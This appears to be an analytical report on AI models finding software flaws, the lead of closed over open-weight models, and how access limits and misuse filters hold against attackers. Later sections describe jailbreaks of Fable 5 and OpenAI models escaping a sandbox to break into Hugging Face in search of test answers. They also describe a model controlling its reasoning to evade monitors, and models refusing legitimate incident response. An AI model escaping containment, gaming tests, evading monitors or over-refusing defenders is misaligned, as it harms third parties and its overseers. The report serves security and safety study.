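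Anthropic's scanner also found one of the worst flaws in curl for years. It could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult. Anthropic reported the flaw on 15 September, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) says the team then cut two weeks from its release schedule and planned to ship the fix, along with 21 others, on 14 October. Even with the shortened schedule, the release date was about a month after the report, for an urgent flaw in a well-run project.

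By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Somebody has to verify each claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and write a public advisory. AI helps with some of this, since reports now usually include a working demonstration of the problem. Some of the patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg, who was already working 50-hour weeks, wrote in May that the load had become a health concern.

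In October the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone could help assess or fix them. It keeps only the more serious ones private until a patch is ready. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws, but saw no alternative. Other overloaded projects may do the same, which would let attackers learn about more flaws before a fix exists.

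### Companies that repair their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much better experience. It used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single version, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of these flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

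The model was only part of the reason, because Mozilla had already built a system around earlier models. The system ran many copies of a model in parallel and told each one to search a particular file. A copy had to write a test that reliably triggered the flaw it suspected, so the system could discard most false alarms before an engineer saw them. The system then checked for duplicates, and staff sorted the flaws, wrote and reviewed patches, and tested them for release. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days of work. It still needs people to deal with every bug.

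Mozilla is deliberately cautious in rating severity. It rates a flaw as high on signs such as certain memory errors, without checking whether anyone could build a real attack from it. An attacker usually needs several flaws to break out of Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla also saw the model repeatedly try one method of escape that failed because engineers had already redesigned that part of the browser. That single change blocked a whole series of attacks, so engineers didn't need to patch each flaw separately.

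Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. This shows how fast a company can find flaws, but Anthropic's account doesn't show how fast Cloudflare can fix them because it leaves out the number repaired.

Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its public launch in spring, using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes much of the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas most open-source flaws are disclosed to volunteers to fix. A company can give its engineers the report, the authority to act on it, and paid time to do so. The comparison with open source is loose because Anthropic did not say how serious the patched flaws were or how many the scanner had found.

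Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, which suggests that such companies can keep up with repairs more generally. However, neither that finding nor Mozilla's total includes flaws still waiting for repair.

### Tools that write patches

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested how much of this repair work machines could do alone. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. A patch counted only if it stopped the attack without breaking the program, and it earned more points than finding the flaw did.

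Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

The finalists patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, while open-source maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. The tasks are very different. In the contest, an automatic test decided whether a patch was good enough. A maintainer also has to consider whether a patch fits the program's design, leaves a similar mistake nearby or will break something for users whose set-up no test covers. Patches are becoming easy to write, but that does little to reduce the time people spend reviewing them.

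AI companies have since developed similar tools. OpenAI's Codex Security and Google DeepMind's CodeMender are agents that search for flaws, then write and test fixes. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that its researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. Anthropic's Claude Security suggests fixes too, each with an estimate of how likely the flaw is to be real and instructions for reproducing it, according to the company's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. A person must approve each patch.

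Curl's experience suggests that such tools help most when the people who find bugs also help fix them, since a long report alone adds to a maintainer's work. Stenberg estimates that Codex Security and two other AI tools, Aisle and ZeroPath, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Besides sending reports, Aisle's engineers wrote dozens of changes to curl's code, and Stenberg has nothing but praise for working with them.

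### Money for repairs

Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund consists of the $35 million in credits it announced in August for open-source security. The fund supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants. Redesigning software may bring the most lasting benefit, as Mozilla's redesign did, because software that rules out a type of mistake needs fewer patches later.

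Like the credits for Project Glasswing, though, the fund cannot pay salaries. Some other funding is more flexible. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* presents the money as a way to help maintainers stay ahead of AI-driven threats. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, added $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* also reports that more than 280,000 maintainers can use its main security tools for free.

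The $12.5 million would come to about $45 for each of those maintainers, so it can make a difference only if it goes to a small number of important projects. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers, but he does not expect them to. Support contracts would address the shortage more directly than further credits, and the companies would be paying for work they already benefit from.

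### Trailing-edge organisations

A released patch still has to reach trailing-edge organisations, such as the hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon want to help. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) introduced the term for any firm that relies on old software and is slow to install patches. Such firms are common. According to British government figures cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password.

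Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was often a reasonable gamble when skilled attackers were scarce, but that cheap AI attacks make it a bad one. AI also helps attackers build exploits sooner, so a firm that caught up with the best defenders of 2025 could still be too slow. Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to spend more on security only after an attack has badly damaged them.

When software makers repair flaws faster, these organisations have more patches to install. Microsoft alone released fixes for a record 600-plus flaws in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), which warns that users may have only hours to install some patches before attacks begin. Even a business that keeps to a two-week patching policy would be exposed for most of that time. Attackers already make heavy use of such gaps. In Verizon's 2026 study, quoted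 in WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity*, 31% of data breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw and 13% with the misuse of login details.

Installing every patch immediately can also do harm. Organisations that ENISA (2026) consulted expected more frequent patching to interrupt services more often. A hospital that restarts its record system every few days may put patients at risk to fix flaws that nobody would have attacked. The organisations also worried about products whose makers no longer support them. When AI finds a flaw in such a product, attackers may learn to exploit it, but the maker will not release a patch.

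For supported software, the most practical step is to start by patching systems that outsiders can reach and flaws that CISA lists as under attack. Attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws, so this makes the task much more manageable, although CISA lists flaws too late to protect the first victims. Software makers can help by making updates easy to install and repeatedly reminding users who have not installed them, as Anthropic recommends.

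Smaller organisations can also outsource much of the work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a small business can get the same standard of protection as a big company by moving its data to a large cloud provider. The provider patches its own servers, but the business still has to secure its staff's computers and accounts.

Water companies cannot move their pumps to the cloud, and CSIS expects protecting old industrial systems to be expensive and require some custom work. It wants Congress to pay for repairs at local utilities and the government to send technical experts. It also wants operators pressured to act. If no patch exists, or an operator cannot stop a machine to install one, the operator can only replace the machine or isolate it from potential attackers.

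## How long does the defenders' lead last?

How much time Project Glasswing gave defenders for these repairs depends on how far ahead Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026 and how soon attackers could get a model as good.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Some experts doubted that Mythos Preview was ahead at all. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its results without seeing the details.

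The largest measured difference is in writing exploits, which is a separate skill from finding flaws. ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws that OpenAI also used to test Astra, measures how far a model gets towards running its own commands in the browser. Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. These scores are not evidence against Schneier's argument, because the model is given the location of the flaw.

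Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two skills separately. For exploits, it combines about fifteen tests into one index and finds Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend. The two models had looked equal to some observers because some of the published results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because several older tests were too easy to separate the models.

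The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing's members also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mosk estimates that access raised the number of published flaws by about 40% compared with firms that could buy the public models, but this estimate has the same weakness.

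Other tests support Schneier more directly. The security company AISLE gave eight models, some of them small and open, code from the FreeBSD operating system containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and finding it among millions of lines is much of the work. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to Mythos at detecting one common website flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier.

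Schneier was probably right that Mythos Preview had no large, proven lead in finding flaws, though the missing data he complained about also make it hard to rule out a lead. Epoch AI thinks its advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit. It did have a real lead in building exploits, and that was the lead attackers had to close.

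### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which attackers can use without filters, take to catch up with closed ones. It counted the months between the release of each open model and the release of closed models that performed about as well.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of the tasks, while the hardest 8 need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking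 skills were level with those of Opus 4.6.

On the 32-step corporate network attack that AISI used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

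The true lag may be somewhat shorter. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would. It also gave each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts do not help with a step the model cannot do.

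A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their filters switched off.

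| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model ran its own commands (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the corporate network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it access to the network. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who tried seven such networks would have more than a 50% chance of taking over at least one. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network.

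By July, Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview, which in April had averaged 22 steps of the attack and completed it three times in ten. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model from February, which fits AISI's estimate of the lag. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that Kimi K3 lagged less in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation going after setbacks.

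### When did an open model catch up?

If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, one would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026, counting from the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. If closed models had stayed on trend and taken another 7 months to reach that level, and open models had followed 4 to 7 months later, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

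It came much sooner than that. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4, about three points below Mythos Preview's. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai reported that score itself and different set-ups can give different results. GLM-5.3 also narrowly beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but Epoch AI considers scores on that test too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

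In late September Anthropic said the defenders' head start was over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger of a free competitor with weak safeguards, and other tests of GLM-5.3 are less conclusive. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry scores the model on Epoch AI's wider index and finds it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview.

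GLM-5.3 is also slightly behind Mythos Preview on Irregular's test of long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Even if it had succeeded on every attempt at those three, its overall success rate would be 23%, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview, assuming Irregular did not change the scenarios between the two tests.

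Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had memorised much of the open-source code used to test how well models find flaws. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what changed, but this does little to help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also recall code in this way, which casts doubt on high flaw-finding scores in general.

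By November 2026, an open-weight model had almost certainly caught up with Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than those in earlier tests. Mythos 5 dates from June and is modestly better than Mythos Preview.

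Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and these networks again had no human defenders. But each successful attack cost only about $42, and AISI did not have to modify Kimi or trick it into helping.

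The lead over open models therefore lasted about five to seven months. By late August, open models had nearly caught up at writing an exploit for a flaw the attacker already knew about, and by November they had caught up at attacking a whole network. In June, Anthropic had expected many other developers to reach this class within 6 to 12 months, or December at the earliest. At least one open model reached it before December.

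Some attackers will have had to wait a little longer, because large models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark in *Import AI 465*. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most criminals would have to rent servers. GLM-5.3 is about a ninth the size.

### Was that long enough to fix the flaws?

Whether a flaw was repaired in time depends on when someone found it. The table counts back from both ends of AISI's range, once for a fast repair and once for a slow one. In the fast case, the software's maker ships a patch in two weeks, the average Anthropic reported for the serious flaws that maintainers had fixed by May, and users install it within another two weeks. In the slow case, the maker takes the full 90 days and users take 63 more, the installation period in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

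| | Days from report to installation | Latest report date if the lead ended on 7 August | Latest report date if the lead ended on 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repair | 28 | 10 July | 10 October |
| Slow repair | 153 | 7 March, a month before the launch | 7 June |

A company such as Mozilla, which could fix hundreds of flaws within weeks, had time for several rounds of finding and fixing them. A volunteer project whose users were slow to update had two months at best, and only for flaws that were checked and reported immediately. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, thousands of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. An open model may not find the same flaws, but it can now search the same public code.

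The second group of Glasswing members, which included power and water companies, joined only on 2 June. By the same calculation, they had a lead of between two and five months.

Even a fast repair may now be too slow, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

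Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although Ament and colleagues first spent more than $100,000 on the wider project. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending. Mozilla is one of the faster software makers and updates Firefox every week, but the successful attacks still show that an attacker with a free model can reach users before a fix does.

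Defenders get a new lead each time a better closed model appears. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into AISI's hardest network, but Martin notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done so. If the lag between closed and open models holds, an open model will match Astra between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier during 2027. A Lawfare article argues that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. It is right that no given level of ability can be kept from criminals for more than a few months, but defenders who can repair their systems quickly still benefit from that delay.

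### What could end a lead sooner

The defenders' lead also depends on how rivals release similar models. On the day Glasswing launched, OpenAI was already finishing one that it planned to give only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If a rival also restricts its model, defenders keep their lead and more of them may share in it. If the rival sells access to the model behind filters, the lead depends on how well the filters work. If it publishes the weights, the lead ends permanently. Z.ai ran its own staged release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, but that is only half the time the fast repair described above requires.

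**Copying a model's outputs.** In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is quicker and cheaper than working everything out from scratch. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this would explain why Kimi K3 was good at general work but poor at exploits, since Anthropic's filters block the answers that would have taught it to attack.

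If that explanation is correct, filters protect the defenders' lead as well as stopping individual attackers. But they can only slow a rival developer down. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so a developer can train a model by trial and error without copying anyone's answers. Z.ai appears to have trained GLM-5.3 this way in its practice environments, and the model's ExploitBench score was more than twice that of GLM-5.2 two months earlier.

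A thief who copied Mythos's weights would have the full model at once, without the filters and account checks that Anthropic runs on its own servers. A criminal group might sell or publish the weights, which would have the same effect as an open release. A state's spies would more likely keep the theft secret and use the model against a few valuable targets. AISI's comparisons cover only models it can test, so defenders could believe they were months ahead of an attacker who already had the same model. Operators of power grids and other likely targets of foreign states therefore have the least reason to count on the full lead of 4 to 7 months.

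## Can access limits and misuse filters keep attackers out?

Attackers can use a restricted model without stealing its weights, either by misusing or stealing an approved account or by getting in through a supplier. Users of a filtered public model can find a way past its safeguards. A model can also do damage without an attacker if it strays from its task during a test.

### Leaked and stolen access

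On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported this account.

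Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The leak seems to have done little harm because the group reportedly chose not to use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic can monitor Glasswing members and cut off anyone who misuses the model, yet these users still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story.

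David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Suppose 3,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 100 users, it would be about 10%. Anthropic's later limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation in its higher tiers therefore make sense. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a leak to a chat group is weak evidence of that.

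Outsiders also steal accounts. In April a software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how criminals resell such access. Both victims had ordinary accounts, and their bills revealed the thefts. An attacker who used a stolen security account sparingly might leave no such clue. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use hardware keys, which make theft much harder but cannot stop a member from misusing the account or sharing the model's output.

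### The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 dispute

The US government's June order against Claude Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same work to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the researchers' results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, which might have produced something more dangerous on a harder target.

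Anthropic argues that the severity of a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks. Its filters block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that a user who gets past the filter may still get nothing dangerous. Anthropic classes Amazon's finding as minor because it considers the unlocked requests part of the safety margin. That is debatable, since Anthropic itself describes vulnerability searches as ambiguous.

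Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute could get Fable 5 to give harmful answers to single questions within hours, according to their leader, Xander Davies, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026). After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps in a row. Another tester had failed with 30 publicly known techniques, so the filters probably stopped familiar tricks but were weaker against experts who invented new ones. Few criminals have the institute's skills, but one expert can share a jailbreak with many people who lack them.

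Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. To catch what the classifier misses, Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, a policy that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as damaging to its relations with customers.

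Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic expects every model to have jailbreaks, so a rating on this scale would give officials a better reason to act than the mere existence of one.

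### What a refusal rate means for a persistent attacker

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error are about three percentage points for Astra and five for Sol.

Other AI models wrote the test requests to trick earlier GPT models, so the 59% figure makes Sol look worse than it would with ordinary users. Half the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned the test. The test covered the model alone, without the filters used in OpenAI's products.

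An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*1 − (refusal rate)ⁿ*

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59% refused | GPT-6 Astra, 91.5% refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Astra's higher refusal rate means that an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average to get one harmful answer, up from two or three. This is an improvement, but 12 attempts still take little time. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because repeating a refused request word for word may never work, while a wording that does work can be reused. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra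 did better than earlier models on that test too.

OpenAI's products have further filters that check what the model does. A fast classifier picks out messages about hacking, and a second model checks whether the response breaks the rules and should be blocked. For riskier uses, another classifier detects patterns inside the model that suggest a harmful answer is coming, and pauses the output while a separate check runs. If these filters stopped nine in ten of Astra's harmful answers, an attacker would succeed in 0.85% of attempts, but would still have an even chance of at least one success after about 80 attempts.

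Four outside firms tested the model and its filters together and, unlike ordinary users, could see which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that got past the rules and left the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has addressed them. Its searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the filters' rules, and one part of the work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The full system is therefore much harder to beat than the 91.5% figure suggests, but a well-funded attacker could probably still get past it.

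### Watching and closing accounts

Account monitoring helps by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets. If OpenAI closed every account after three refusals, an attacker facing a 91.5% refusal rate would have a 23% chance of getting a harmful answer before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance would be 93%. Closing accounts therefore works only if attackers find them hard to replace. Identity checks make replacement harder, but attackers can get around them by buying stolen accounts.

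A real attack usually takes more than one harmful answer, so monitors also get many chances to notice it. If each answer takes 12 attempts, an attacker who needed ten answers would make about 120 attempts, nearly all of them refused. But an attacker can divide the work into requests that each look harmless and spread them across conversations, accounts and products. OpenAI lists this tactic among the threats it plans for, along with stolen identities in its trusted programmes.

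Banning accounts after three refusals would also punish honest users. If the filters wrongly refused 5% of a penetration tester's requests, the tester would lose the account after 60 requests on average. OpenAI uses a graduated response instead. It may watch a suspicious account more closely, make the model refuse a wider range of security requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. This is fairer to defenders, but it gives an attacker more attempts than an immediate ban would.

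### A break-in with no malicious user

These checks on customers could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was using the models itself. It was running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and had switched off its misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator privileges in one of OpenAI's own research systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

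The models kept looking for shortcuts partly because some tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in messages they left for one another. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the models already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it.

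An OpenAI team had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and later found that its models had also used exposed login details to enter a few accounts at other companies.

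OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. In later tests, putting a model in ChatGPT's normal set-up made it over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and a new one may look different.

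OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, isolated risky tests more strictly and extended its monitoring to them. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also built a test designed to induce a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Good behaviour in tests is only partly reassuring, however, because OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to sabotage a task.

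Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A developer has to test a model without its filters to learn how dangerous it is, so the risk begins before anyone decides who may use it. Staged release depends on these tests, and only secure test environments and close monitoring can make them safe.

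### What safeguards cost defenders

When Hugging Face tried to respond to the break-in, Anthropic's models refused to help. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then gave Hugging Face trusted access, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into such refusals with all the leading models. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while Sol completed only 2% even with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model whose refusals security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3%.

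Standard Sol's score of 1.5% comes from a test that covers only the most sensitive requests, such as one for a program that reads a browser's saved cookies without the permission prompts that normally protect them. A thief could use that program as easily as a tester, so the score does not mean that Sol wrongly refuses 98.5% of security work. With Blue access, Sol and Astra both complete 100% of test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. The restrictions therefore mainly hinder penetration testers and exploit researchers who lack Red access, and anyone who needs help before a developer has approved them.

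Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task stops if it runs through software that a business has connected to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

A stricter filter blocks more attackers, but it also blocks more honest users. The table uses made-up figures for 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers.

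| Filter | Attackers' requests answered | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: stops 90% of attackers' requests and 1% of honest ones | 10 | 999 |
| Strict: stops 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of honest ones | 1 | 4,995 |

The strict filter stops nine more of the attackers' requests but blocks 3,996 more honest ones, or 444 for each additional attacker request it stops. That may be worthwhile if an answer could help shut down a power grid, but not if it only explains a flaw that anyone can look up. The benefit is also smaller than it looks, because a blocked attacker can try again and a busy defender may give up.

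A high refusal rate does not prove that a filter is good at telling attackers from defenders. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, refused 87.5% of the jailbreak requests, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

Verified access can reduce both kinds of error. If identity checks kept out 90 of the 100 requests from attackers in the example, the lenient filter would answer only one of the remaining ten. That matches the strict filter while blocking about a fifth as many honest requests. However, the attackers who get past an identity check are likely to be the most capable, and they would then have a model with fewer limits.

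Filters protect people only while attackers lack an equally good open-weight model. The IAPS framework would loosen limits once free tools can do the same work. The first question on Anthropic's proposed scale is how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, and the answer could help developers decide when a filter no longer protects people.

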